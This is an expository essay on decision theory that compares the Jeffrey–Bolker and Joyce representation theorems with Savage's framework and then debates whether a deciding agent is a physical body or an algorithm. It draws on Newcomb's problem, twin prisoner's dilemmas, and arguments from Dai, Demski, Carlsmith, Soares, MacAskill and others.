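The impartiality axiom lets us infer probabilities from preferences. If X and Y are equally good, Z is better than both, and X is likelier than Y, then "X or Z" is more likely than "Y or Z" to be true through its worse alternative, so the agent prefers "Y or Z". If she is indifferent between the two, X and Y are equally likely. Broome admits that this explanation already assumes expected utility, which the axiom is meant to support. He adds that Savage's axiom about prizes has the same defect.

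Jeffrey–Bolker is a framework for beliefs and desires, and people can combine it with different rules of choice. Broome, for instance, accepts desirability as a measure of how good something would be, but not as a guide to action, so V has a use even if EDT is false. He thinks a self-interested player in the twin prisoner's dilemma ought to defect, yet would rightly be pleased to learn that she was going to cooperate.

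### Two pairs of numbers for the same preferences

Jeffrey–Bolker preferences usually don't determine a single probability function. If P and V represent an agent's preferences, so do

P′(X) = P(X) × (cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. Here T is a proposition that is certain to be true, such as "it will rain or it won't".

- ad − bc > 0, which keeps V′ in the same order as V.
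- cV(T) + d = 1, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.
- cV(X) + d > 0 for every X the agent ranks, which keeps the new probabilities positive.

Suppose the walker thinks she is equally likely to take or leave her umbrella, and gives rain a probability of 0.6 either way. With the utilities from before, V(T) is 4.5. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = −0.1 and d = 1.45. All three conditions hold, since ad − bc is 1.45, cV(T) + d is 1, and cV(X) + d is always at least 0.45.

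| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take, rain | 0.3 | 5 | 0.285 | 5.26 |
| Take, no rain | 0.2 | 5 | 0.19 | 5.26 |
| Leave, rain | 0.3 | 0 | 0.435 | 0 |
| Leave, no rain | 0.2 | 10 | 0.09 | 22.22 |
| Take | 0.5 | 5 | 0.475 | 5.26 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 4 | 0.525 | 3.81 |
| T | 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

Both pairs rank every proposition in the same order, including combinations that the table leaves out. But they describe different beliefs. In the first pair, rain is equally likely whether she takes the umbrella or leaves it. In the second, the probability of rain is 60% if she takes the umbrella and 83% if she leaves it.

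EDT gives the same advice with either pair because it only needs the order of V, but CDT does not. Suppose she knows that carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so she uses the same probability of rain for both acts. With the first pair, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4, so she should take it. With the second, the probability of rain is 0.72, so taking the umbrella is worth 5.26 and leaving it is worth 0.28 × 22.22, or about 6.22, and she should leave it. Preferences between propositions therefore don't provide enough information for a causal theory, even when we add the fact that the umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

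Bolker and Jeffrey attributed the looseness to the smaller set of preferences they start from. Savage gets a unique probability by also asking the agent about impossible acts. There are two ways to get uniqueness without such acts. The first is to let desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. Then c must be 0, since otherwise cV(X) + d would be negative for some X, and with c = 0 the probabilities can't change. The second, mentioned in the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, is to add judgments about which propositions are more likely. In the table, P makes taking and leaving equally likely and P′ makes leaving more likely, so a judgment comparing the two would rule out at least one of the pairs.

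### Joyce's theorem

Joyce chose to add judgments of likelihood. His theorem starts with two rankings, one of how likely things are and one of how desirable they are, both under suppositions. The agent can judge, for example, that getting wet is likelier supposing she leaves the umbrella than supposing she takes it. If the rankings satisfy his seven axioms, they determine a unique probability under each supposition, and desirabilities that are unique apart from the zero and the unit. The type is

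Likelihood ranking × Preference ranking → Probability × Desirability

The proof applies a version of Bolker's theorem to one supposition at a time. This gives a separate scale of desirability for each supposition, and these scales can't be compared directly. To line up two scales, Joyce finds two propositions under one supposition that are exactly as desirable as two under the other. He also assumes that supposing something changes what an agent believes but not what she fundamentally wants.

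The axioms don't specify what it means to suppose an act. We get EDT if we require the likelihood ranking to follow ordinary conditional probability, and CDT if we require it to follow the agent's beliefs about what her acts would cause.

Before this, EDT had a better foundation than CDT. Gibbard's approach relied on Savage's constant acts. Brad Armendt's approach used a theory by Peter Fishburn that requires *mitigators*, acts that can offset any difference in how good two conditions are. Joyce gives the example of an act that would make someone indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in five minutes and a thousand years of peace.

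Joyce's theorem removes this advantage but doesn't help a player choose between one box and two, because her causal beliefs must already be in the likelihood ranking. The theorem therefore falls between the two readings, since it constructs probabilities and utilities from rankings but does not derive beliefs from preferences alone. Joyce defends this, arguing that it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to those of rational desire.

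### Probabilities about one's own choice

Savage's framework couldn't contain the walker's probability of 0.5 for taking the umbrella, because "I choose act f" isn't a state. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi thought that an agent should have no probabilities for the acts she is choosing between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Levi's objection to Jeffrey as the claim that such probabilities "cannot be sensibly interpreted".

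One argument for this view is that betting on your own choice can change what you choose. Suppose the walker is 70% confident that she will take the umbrella. On a common account of probability, she should be willing to pay up to $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if she does. But owning the ticket gives her a new reason to take the umbrella, and if she acts on it, the ticket is worth the full $100. So the price she would pay doesn't measure how confident she was before anyone offered the bet.

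Levi also argued that an agent who is sure she will choose rationally must be sure she won't choose any inferior act. If an act is an option only if she hasn't ruled out doing it, the inferior acts are no longer options, and she has nothing left to deliberate about.

Wlodek Rabinowicz and Joyce replied in separate papers in 2002 that such probabilities are meaningful and that deliberation often requires them. The betting argument shows at most that a bet disturbs the probability it is supposed to measure, not that there was no probability to measure. A friend who knows the walker well could have the same 70% confidence without this difficulty. Levi's second argument depends on treating "I won't do it" as "I can't do it". An agent may also become certain only when she finishes deliberating.

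Newcomb's problem gives a reason to think that even causal theorists use these probabilities. Let q be the player's probability that she will take one box. Her probability that the box is full should then be

0.99q + 0.01(1 − q)

If she can't have a value for q, it is hard to see how she could use the predictor's record to form a view about the box. Taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever q is, so a causal agent doesn't need the value here. She would need it in a problem where the best act depended on how likely the box was to be full.

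EDT can do without q, though it seems to need q more directly because it uses P(o | a), the probability of an outcome given an act, which is usually defined as P(o and a) / P(a). The size of P(a) makes no difference to the comparison between acts, as long as it isn't zero. An evidential theorist who agreed with Levi could therefore treat probabilities given an act as basic inputs and leave out P(a). So Levi's objection affects Jeffrey's framework more than the rule of conditioning on acts.

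### Acts of probability zero

If P(a) is zero, the usual definition of conditional probability divides zero by zero. Such propositions also conflict with the averaging axiom in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory. If Y had probability zero, "X or Y" would be exactly as desirable as X, but the axiom requires it to rank strictly between X and Y when one is more desirable than the other. Bolker therefore excluded any proposition that the agent is certain is false.

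This causes trouble when the proposition is one of her options. As the walker becomes more confident that she will take the umbrella, V(T) gets closer to V(take):

| P(take) | V(take) | V(leave) | V(T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 4 | 4.99 |
| 1 | 5 | undefined | 5 |

When she is certain that she will take the umbrella, taking it is no better than T, so she appears indifferent to doing what she has just decided to do. Jeffrey replied that we should compare her new valuation of T with the one she had before she decided. She can then see that she is better off.

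Joyce thinks this leaves part of the problem unsolved. Someone who is sure she will do A may still think B would have been better than C. If B and C both have probability zero, Jeffrey's theory can't distinguish them. Joyce recommends *Rényi–Popper measures*, which take the probability of one proposition given another as basic, so that P(S | B) can have a value even when P(B) is zero.

The repair lets EDT evaluate acts the agent has ruled out, but it requires more input. The agent's ordinary probabilities determine P(S | B) only when P(B) is positive. When P(B) is zero, she has to supply the value separately. Joyce also cautions that these measures describe what to believe if B is in fact true, not what would happen if she did B, so they don't turn evidential values into causal ones.

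### Probability as a degree of caring

In Savage's and Jeffrey's theories, probabilities still represent beliefs. Wei Dai questions this in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*. He thinks of probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world and considers four accounts of what the weights could mean:

1. One world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one.
2. All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
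3. Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
4. All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each one.

Each account has to explain the weights an agent has before she observes anything. Dai considers a *universal distribution*, which gives each history the probability that a certain kind of computer would produce it from random input. The probabilities depend on which computer we use, and nothing the agent could know at the start favours one computer over another. He leans towards the fourth account because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. That account also suits updateless decision theory, where the agent never changes the weights in response to what she observes.

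The fourth account is possible because decisions depend on probability multiplied by utility. Suppose we lower the walker's weight for rain from 0.6 to 0.3 and double her utilities in the rain. Suppose we also raise her weight for dry weather from 0.4 to 0.7 and multiply her utilities there by 4/7. Taking the umbrella still has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it still has 4. We therefore can't tell from her choices whether she thinks rain is likely or cares more about what happens if it rains. Savage avoids this by requiring an outcome to have the same utility in every state, so his unique probability depends on that requirement.

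A commenter on Dai's post objected that if no fact determines the weights, an agent might as well adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything goes her way. Dai answered that this would be like raising one's utility function to infinity, since the agent already cares about the other worlds and ignoring them wouldn't make them better. He asked whether the commenter would start putting all his money into lottery tickets if he were convinced that all possible worlds are real.

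This explains why someone who cares about simple, orderly worlds shouldn't try to stop, but not what would be wrong with a person who had cared only about lucky worlds from the start. We would normally say that she has a false belief about her chances in the lottery, but on Dai's account she merely has unusual values. Some defenders of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics also read probabilities as degrees of caring, but they have a principle for how much an agent should care about each branch, and Dai has no such principle for possible worlds in general.

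### Utility without complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski argues against treating utility as a function of complete descriptions of the world, a view he calls *reductive utility*. On this view, a world is a full physical configuration of the universe, utility has the type World → Number, and some program can compute a world's utility to any desired accuracy.

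Demski's first complaint is that people care about things like beauty and consciousness, so if a world is an arrangement of quarks, the utility function has to contain a complete method for detecting beauty in quarks. His second is that the computability requirement excludes preferences that seem reasonable. Suppose an agent gets 10 if she ever presses a certain button and −10 if she never does. We can write her history as a string of digits, with 1 for each day she presses it and 0 for each day she doesn't. A program that reads the string can stop when it finds a 1, but it will search forever if every digit is 0, so no program can compute this utility for every history.

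He prefers to assign utility to events, as Jeffrey and Bolker do:

Event → Number

In their framework, every proposition divides into more specific ones, so no proposition describes a world completely. The agent evaluates "I press the button today" without first evaluating all the worlds in which it is true. The values it assigns to different propositions must still satisfy the averaging formula.

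The button causes no difficulty for such an agent if her probabilities are simple. Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to never pressing it, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to pressing it on the second, and so on. Her expected utility is 0 at the start. If she hasn't pressed it after one day, the probability that she ever will falls to 1/3 and her expected utility to about −3.3. After two days, they are 1/5 and −6. She can calculate these numbers without evaluating an infinite string. Pressing the button at once is worth 10, so she presses it.

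A reviewer of the post replied that this works only because the probabilities are convenient. Suppose somebody picks a computer program at random, and the button goes down on day n if the program stops after n steps. The probability of what the button does over any finite series of days is easy to compute. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program eventually stops, which no program can compute. So assigning utility to events doesn't guarantee that an agent can calculate the expected utilities she needs.

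The reviewer also doubted that we need preferences like these, since they may leave an agent with no best policy. If waiting another day to press the button is always slightly better but waiting forever loses everything, every plan to press it is worse than one that waits a day longer. For the problem about quarks, the reviewer suggested keeping a utility function but defining it on worlds described in terms of things the agent cares about, such as people. Demski answered that we aren't clear about what those things are, and that our value judgments may switch between several ways of describing the world. In reply to another commenter, he argued that an agent can always add another detail to a world she imagines, so there may be no complete description for a utility function to take as input.

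## Is the thing that decides an algorithm or a physical process?

Probabilities and utilities let an agent evaluate a supposition such as "I cooperate", but they don't determine whether "I" refers to her body or her reasoning.

On the *physical view*, the agent is one physical system and controls what that system does. It evaluates each action *a* by supposing "this body does *a* now". On the *algorithmic view*, the agent is a computation and controls its output wherever the computation runs or someone accurately predicts it. It evaluates *a* by supposing "this computation returns *a* on this input".

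### What each view takes as input

The physical view has the type

World-model × Pointer → Act

The pointer picks out one body at one time. An agent needs it because a complete description of the world, like a map without a "you are here" sign, doesn't show her which person in it she is. Schwarz (2026) makes a similar point about eyesight. He learns from his visual system that a red wall is about a metre ahead, but not that Wolfgang Schwarz is a metre from a red wall at 12:04 UTC on 22 January 2026.

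The algorithmic view has the type

World-model × Source code × Observation → Output

If the thing that decides is an algorithm, the world-model must include every place where something runs the code or works out what it would return. The agent doesn't need to know which of these places she is in, because the code gives the same output for the same observation in all of them. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky summarizes his early theory by saying that an agent should choose "as though controlling the logical output" of a computation.

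Wei Dai's updateless decision theory replaced "I do Y" with "source code S returns Y on input X". He explained why in a 2024 online discussion started by Anthony DiGiovanni, who doubts the algorithmic view. An artificial agent could know its own source code exactly, so it could define the consequences of doing Y as whatever follows logically from "S outputs Y". But even a superintelligent agent could not know every detail of itself as a physical system, so Dai doesn't see how to give "this physical system does Y" an equally exact meaning.

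For example, the twin prisoner's dilemma can be written as a program that calls S once for each player and then pays out according to the table. If S returns "cooperate", both calls return "cooperate", and the program pays each player $1,000,000. This result follows by substitution, and the program doesn't need to mark either call as "me".

People don't know their own source code, so Dai isn't sure how to apply his theory to them. He says this makes him somewhat suspicious of the algorithmic view, though he doesn't think the physical view helps. DiGiovanni replies that "decision" may just be a vague concept. A person can ask what she should expect if her brain goes through the process she calls deciding to do X, even if she can't describe every neuron. This is a good answer for an evidentialist, since people can assign probabilities to loosely described events. A causal theorist also has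 to explain how the body could have done something else. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists several readings of this, including one in which a miracle overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice. So the physical view also involves imagining something that the agent's actual make-up rules out.

### Subjunctive dependence

Suppose two people in different countries enter 6288 + 1048 into their calculators, and both see 7336. Neither calculator affects the other, but the match is no coincidence. Yudkowsky and Soares say both displays *subjunctively depend* on the function the calculators compute. If the sum had a different value, both displays would be different.

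Two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function when they both compute it. They can compute it at different times, so a predictor who worked out an agent's choice yesterday can depend on the same function as the agent does today.

Two things can be correlated without performing the same calculation. A falling barometer and a coming storm go together because low air pressure causes both, but they have no calculation in common. The calculators also have a common cause, since engineers designed both to add correctly, but to predict which number they will show, we have to do the sum as well as know the design.

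A defender of the physical view can accept that two systems compute the same function, but she denies that supposing her own body acts differently means supposing the function has a different value. If two calculators did the same calculation and somebody tampered with one so that it showed 3159 instead of 7336, the other would still show 7336.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma on two graphs

MacDermott and colleagues express this disagreement in their physical and logical graphs. In their version, the twins know that they share source code and that it will compile into the same policy for both. They can find out what the policy does only by making the decision. Let q be the agent's probability that it cooperates.

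A causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. Variables are measured the same way in both graphs, but an intervention on the agent's policy has a different meaning in each. In the physical graph, it changes the result of compiling the code only on her machine, while in the logical graph it changes the result everywhere the code is compiled.

| | Physical graph | Logical graph |
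|---|---|---|
| Chance that the twin cooperates if we set her policy to "cooperate" | q | 1 |
| Chance that the twin cooperates if we set her policy to "defect" | q | 0 |
| Value of cooperating | q × $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Value of defecting | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Choice | defect | cooperate |

In both columns, the agent has the same utilities and follows the same rule, which is to apply the do operator to her policy and pick the option with the higher expected value. She picks a different option in each column only because the graphs differ.

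An experiment on one machine would support the physical graph, because altering one twin's compiled policy would leave the other's unchanged. The functional theorist can reply that the agent decides by running the code, which her twin also runs, and that this is different from having someone alter her compiled copy.

The logical graph has an arrow from the agent's policy to her twin's, whereas the twin would draw the arrow the other way. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the two policies could instead cause each other, but they model the world from one agent's perspective, so their graph still contains a pointer to that agent. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by putting a separate node for the shared function above both twins.

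### A copy that never disagrees

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument for cooperating doesn't rely on either graph. In his version, the agent is a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself. Somebody makes a perfect copy, moves it far away and gives both programs identical inputs, including a simulated room with a whiteboard and markers. Each program can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, the same payoffs as before.

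An agent and its exact copy run the same program on the same inputs, so they must give the same output. Whatever the agent writes on its whiteboard also appears on the copy's, even if the copy is light years away. Carlsmith concludes that the agent in effect controls what its copy does. He also argues that causal decision theory uses the wrong numbers here. A causal agent that is 99% sure its copy will defect expects $10,000 from cooperating, although an agent that cooperates is certain to receive $1,000,000 because its copy will cooperate too.

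The argument also seems to imply control over the past. Suppose the copying happens on Monday and the choice on Friday. The program's state on Monday, together with its rules, already determines its choice on Friday. If the agent is still free to choose on Friday, it is free to choose what Monday's state leads to. Carlsmith accepts this, but he distinguishes controlling the past from changing it, because what happened on Monday never changes. He adds that the future of a deterministic world is just as settled, and we still think people control parts of it.

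A causal decision theorist could object that this proves too much. If the program is going to take the $1,000, it can't send the million either, yet every theory has to consider acts that the agent won't do. But the agent can exclude "one sends and the other takes" before deciding anything, because that outcome is impossible whatever the program is. Only the details of this particular program rule out "both send", and the agent hasn't worked those out yet.

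Carlsmith's case therefore counts strongly against causal decision theory, but it doesn't establish the algorithmic view. An evidentialist who thinks she is a single body will also cooperate, since cooperating is conclusive evidence that her copy does. *Decisions are not about changing the world* treats the ordinary twin prisoner's dilemma in a similar way. It starts by listing the only two possible worlds, one where both twins cooperate and one where both defect, without first settling whether the agent is a body or a computation.

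### What "you" refers to

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper on functional decision theory, agrees that the agent should cooperate. But he thinks Carlsmith finds the case magical because Carlsmith takes "you" to refer to one of the two machines. Soares says that if the same mind runs in two places and has seen the same things in both, there is no further fact about which one is you. When you act, both machines act, and neither has to influence the other from a distance.

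Soares also distinguishes a person from the procedure she uses to make a particular choice. Two people might need identical minds to draw identical pictures, but to make the same choice in a simple game they may only need to share a small piece of reasoning. His example is a stag hunt, in which two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but each can catch a hare alone. If he and Carlsmith both recognise the game and do the same calculation, that calculation governs both their choices, but neither man controls the other.

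Soares makes the same point with a calculator. Suppose one person uses one to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the answer. Later, someone else does the same division while checking whether 1331 is prime. It would be odd to say that the second person's longer calculation caused the first person's bet. For the same reason, Soares doesn't think he personally controls the past in Newcomb's problem. He thinks his decision procedure controls what comes after each place where it runs, including in the predictor's earlier reasoning.

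Carlsmith answered that he identifies with his whole self, so he would still feel that he controlled something far away. He suspected that they would end up arguing about terminology, and Soares accepted that part of the disagreement could come down to how we define "you". The recommendation to cooperate doesn't depend on that definition, because an agent can regard her copy as somebody else and still cooperate, as long as she believes that its action would vary with hers.

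### Garrabrant's three axes

Garrabrant treated the question of what the agent is as one of three separate choices in a 2021 conversation. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021) records it. The participants included Garrabrant and Demski from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Garrabrant's axes were:

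- algorithmic or physical
- causal or evidential
- updateless or updateful

The three axes give eight positions. Garrabrant thought the paper on functional decision theory was mostly about the first axis, which he believed most decision theorists hadn't really considered. He was partly inclined to think that an ideal reasoner would be algorithmic, evidential and updateless, but he warned that an agent that pretended to be ideal could do catastrophically badly.

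Carlsmith asked whether the first axis was just the choice between policies and acts. Demski thought not, because controlling all your instances is a different idea from controlling your policy. He suggested splitting the algorithmic side in two:

| What the agent is | What she evaluates |
|---|---|
| one instance | acts for that instance |
| all her instances | an act for all of them at once |
| her policy | whole policies |

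With three options on this axis, there are 12 positions. Demski pointed out that someone who accepted the middle row but not the last might solve Newcomb's problem and still be confused by transparent Newcomb, where the predictor responds to what the player would do on seeing a full box. Dai's example of numbered copies also separates these two rows, because only choosing a policy guarantees that the copies give different answers.

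Demski regarded the other two axes as open questions, but said that almost everyone who had thought much about the first agreed that an agent controls the policy of agents who "sufficiently resemble" her. DiGiovanni was puzzled by this confidence. He shares the intuition that an agent should cooperate with an exact copy, but points out that evidential decision theory can explain that intuition on the physical view. He also finds many of the verdicts that Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to less obvious than they do, because the problems are so unlike the ones people normally face.

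### Does the difference matter to an evidentialist?

MacDermott and colleagues have six theories instead of Garrabrant's eight positions because they think the first axis makes no difference to evidential theories. They argue that evidence about what this body decides is also evidence about what similar agents decide in similar situations, and vice versa. They therefore treat the dispute as one between two notions of causation.

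In the standard twin prisoner's dilemma, an evidentialist expects $1,000,000 whether she supposes that her body cooperates or that her procedure returns "cooperate". But the expected payoffs can differ if her body doesn't always do what her procedure returns.

Suppose that each twin's body has a 10% chance of doing the opposite of what the procedure returns, and that the two errors are independent. The expected payoffs then depend on how confident the agent is about her procedure's output:

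| Supposition | "Cooperate" has probability 1/2 | "Cooperate" has probability 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| My body cooperates | $820,000 | $100,719 |
| My body defects | $181,000 | $101,009 |
| My procedure returns "cooperate" | $900,100 | $900,100 |
| My procedure returns "defect" | $100,900 | $100,900 |

When both outputs are equally likely, an evidentialist cooperates on either view. In the last column, she is almost sure that her procedure returns "defect". If her body cooperated, that would almost certainly be an error, so she would learn very little about her twin from it. On the physical view, defecting is therefore $290 better, which fits what she already expected to do. On the algorithmic view, she still cooperates, because she supposes that the procedure returns a different output, not that her body moves differently.

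A defender of the physical view can condition on an earlier event, such as DiGiovanni's process of deciding in the brain. If errors occur only after that event, it is as informative as the procedure's output, and the views agree again. But a brain or computer can also make a mistake while deciding. So MacDermott and colleagues are right about agents whose physical decisions perfectly reveal what their procedures return. For other agents, the distinction can matter to an evidentialist, even if errors are rare.

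They mention Dai's theory as a possible counterexample. Dai intended it to be algorithmic, evidential and updateless, but it seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the smoking lesion. They reply that the dependence Dai had in mind looks more like logical causation than evidence.

Whether the agent knows which program she runs also matters. Suppose the lesion works by changing which program a person runs. If an agent already knows her program, she learns nothing more about the lesion from its output or from her body's act. If she doesn't know it, "I smoke" is evidence that she runs the program that people with the lesion run. "Program S returns 'smoke'" is a fact about S, and she can't infer from it alone whether S is her program.

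### Which algorithm does a body run?

The algorithmic view assumes there is a fact about which computations a physical system carries out. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind, which would make such facts trivial.

A machine that alternates between two states, A and B, might go through ABABABA over seven minutes. Over the same seven minutes, a rock's surroundings keep affecting it, so its exact physical state is different in each minute. We can call these states s1 to s7. If we define "A" as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and "B" as being in s2, s4 or s6, the rock also goes through ABABABA. We could make it match any other sequence by grouping the states differently.

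John Searle made a similar claim in 1990, when he said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar because some pattern of molecular movements in it had the same structure as the program. He concluded that computation depends on how an observer interprets a physical system and isn't part of the system's physics.

If Putnam and Searle are right, rocks and walls all run the agent's decision procedure. Subjunctive dependence would then be everywhere, and supposing that the procedure gave a different output would mean supposing that all the rocks and walls were different too.

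David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that this kind of mapping only describes what the object actually did. To run a program, a system must also be one that would have done what the program specifies in other circumstances. For example, a procedure might return "take the umbrella" on a forecast of rain and "leave it" on a forecast of dry weather. After a forecast of rain, we can label the states of a rock so that it "returned" "take the umbrella". But this doesn't mean the rock would have returned "leave it" if the forecast had been dry.

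Chalmers found that this condition was too weak, since a simple device with a clock and a dial can meet it for any machine of Putnam's kind. He therefore also required that each part of the program's state have its own physical part, and that these physical parts affect one another as the program specifies. A rock doesn't have the parts and interactions that a complicated program requires. On this account, one object can still run many computations, but not all of them.

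MacAskill's objection to functional decision theory concerns systems that plainly do compute something. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and omits it where ours shows one. If the sign has its usual meaning in the foreign country, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. If people there use the sign the other way round, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes here, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret the symbols.

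In Newcomb's problem, he argues, if whether the predictor runs the player's algorithm depends on our interpretation, then functional decision theory recommends taking one box on one interpretation and two on another. He also worries that too many processes would count as running the player's algorithm. If some process in the US economy happened to have the same structure as the player's procedure, then supposing that the procedure had a different output would require supposing that the economy was different too.

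DiGiovanni holds the related view that algorithms are abstractions we use to represent physical processes that turn inputs into outputs. On this view, saying that two systems "run the same algorithm" means that one of our descriptions fits both. A physical evidentialist can use such descriptions to make predictions without treating the algorithm as the thing that decides.

### Answers to the objection

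The foreign calculator is less of a problem than it seems, because both calculators' displays vary with the same sum, whichever way we read the minus sign. If someone enters 2 + 2, one shows 4 and the other shows −4. If the total were 5, they would show 5 and −5. Similarly, a predictor could write "one box" as 1 or 0, and what matters to the player is whether the money in the box varies with the calculation she is carrying out. The two systems don't need to run the same algorithm under every interpretation. But this reply doesn't settle which shared calculations matter, because we can find some function that any two systems both compute if we describe them loosely enough.

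Dai's theory avoids part of the difficulty by treating the universe as a program. The agent then has to find out which other parts of that program always return the same outputs as S. This mathematical question has a definite answer, but she won't always be able to find it. *Decision Theories* explains that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and the halting problem both imply that no program can correctly work out the output of every other program. An agent may therefore fail to recognise a copy of herself, even though there is a fact about whether it is one. However, someone still has to specify which program describes a given physical system.

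Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory meant to do this. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes it as a formal version of the view that whether something exists depends on whether a particular computation runs anywhere in the universe. The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy discusses in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Infra-Bayesianism uses ideas from the study of imprecise probabilities to handle an agent who can't assume that the true environment is among her hypotheses. A formal definition of when a computation runs would answer MacAskill directly if it counted the predictor's simulation and excluded coincidental matches in the economy.

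One can also give up the idea that subjunctive dependence is an objective fact. A commenter on *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* couldn't believe that anything in the universe links one person's decision to another's, and thought the link was in how each person models the other. On this view, Putnam's rocks aren't a problem, because no sensible agent would model them as making her decisions. But two agents with the same physical information could disagree about whether to cooperate without either being wrong about the world.

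In the discussion with DiGiovanni, another participant asked why an agent couldn't see herself as several physical objects. Such an agent could control both twins' bodies without being an abstract computation. But she would need a rule for which objects to include. The obvious rule is to include everything that runs her algorithm, which again raises the question of what counts as running an algorithm.

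### How similar is similar enough?

Exact copies are rare, so most practical cases depend on what Demski meant by agents who "sufficiently resemble" one another. Beckstead asked him how this would work in an election. If I vote for a candidate, how many extra votes beyond my own should I think she gets?

Demski gave an evidential answer, which depends on how strongly my decision correlates with other people's. The correlation usually gets much stronger if I leave out some of what I know. A commenter suggested starting with a small case of ten voters and two candidates. Either every voter has a 60% chance of choosing the first candidate or every voter has a 40% chance, and the two possibilities are equally likely.

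If I vote for the first candidate, the probability that voters favour her rises to 60%. Each of the other nine voters then has a 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% chance of voting for her. If I vote against her, that chance is 48%. Over nine voters, the difference comes to 0.36 votes, so an evidentialist should count their own vote as 1.36 votes.

On the algorithmic view, the extra 0.36 counts only if it comes from shared reasoning about how to vote. If the voters are alike only because they all watched the same news, my reasoning doesn't determine theirs. Demski added that few voters think about decision theory this way, so those who do should mostly act as though they had one vote each.

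The same distinction applies to the imperfect twin that does what the agent does 80% of the time. Perhaps it runs her procedure 60% of the time and tosses a fair coin otherwise, which gives 60% + 20% = 80%. Or perhaps it follows an unrelated rule that has happened to agree with her in 80% of past cases. Let t be the probability that the twin runs her procedure, and suppose that its behaviour is otherwise independent of hers. On the algorithmic view, she gains this much on average by cooperating:

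t × $1,000,000 − $1,000

For the twin that sometimes tosses a coin, t is 0.6 and cooperating is better by $599,000. For the twin with the unrelated rule, t is 0 and defecting is better by $1,000. At these stakes, cooperating is better whenever t is above 0.001, so even a small chance of a shared procedure is enough to justify it.

Soares breaks down a predictor's accuracy in a similar way. A predictor who reasons correctly about the agent 95% of the time and does no better than a coin toss otherwise is right 97.5% of the time. Carlsmith doubted that we can always break accuracy down like this, and Soares agreed that it only works in simple problems.

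A rough predictor may not give an evidentialist a reason to take only one box either. Demski thinks an evidential agent will eventually learn to take both boxes if the predictor knows no more than she does about what she will do. She already knows enough about her own decision that her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction.

Using t handles uncertainty about whether two systems share a procedure, but not cases where they share only part of one. Soares thinks they only need to share the part that makes the decision in question. Carlsmith imagines a copy that wears a different coloured hat, and another that wants to make paperclips while the original wants to create utopias. He would still cooperate if their choices remained strongly correlated. A functional theorist has to know whether the hats or the values affect the part of the procedure that decides. A commenter on *Stop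 doing decision theory without metaphysics* pointed out that without a general test for this, a functional agent can only reliably cooperate with exact copies of its source code.

The same commenter gave an example of how easily people could mistake imitation for a shared procedure. A very intelligent human plays a prisoner's dilemma against a machine that has cooperated with several FDT agents. The human works out that an FDT agent would cooperate, so the human cooperates too. But the machine works out that the human would have cooperated whatever the machine did, so it defects. The human's act matched an FDT agent's, but it didn't depend on the machine's choice in the way an FDT agent's would have.

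MacAskill argues that any strict test for whether something is computing the player's choice would produce implausible jumps. Suppose that some physical condition, like the lesion in the smoking case, makes people take one box and also directly causes money to be in the opaque box. Functional decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because nothing is computing the player's choice. Now suppose that a person looks for the condition and puts the money in the box when she finds it. If she counts as a predictor, the theory recommends taking one box. In a series of such people, each understanding slightly more about what she is doing than the last, the recommendation must switch at some point from two boxes to one.

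A functional theorist could point out that thresholds are common in decision theory. A tiny change in the chance of rain can change whether the walker takes her umbrella. But at the walker's threshold her two options are almost equally good, while the player's options could differ by hundreds of thousands of dollars on either side of her threshold. Dependence that came in degrees would remove this jump, but Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence as computing the same function, which doesn't come in degrees.

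### Does the algorithmic view need its own metaphysics?

Elias Schmied's 2026 essay *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that people who debate functional decision theory often overlook their real disagreement, which is about what exists. His example is a near-perfect predictor who threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless the agent pays $100. The predictor loses a little by making the threat, and he only makes it if he expects her to pay. Everyone agrees that before he makes his prediction, she would benefit from becoming an agent who refuses to pay. The difficult case is an artificial agent that receives the threat the moment somebody switches it on, before it can make any commitment.

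Schmied sees three ways to justify refusing at that point:

- There are other branches of reality, and the agent's policy protects it there.
- Refusing makes the present situation impossible, so that something else happened instead.
- The agent may be the abstract computation that determines whether the threat occurs at all.

He sympathises with these ideas but thinks their defenders should state them openly. In the introduction to his series of posts, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he says he will argue that the metaphysics this kind of decision theory needs is true.

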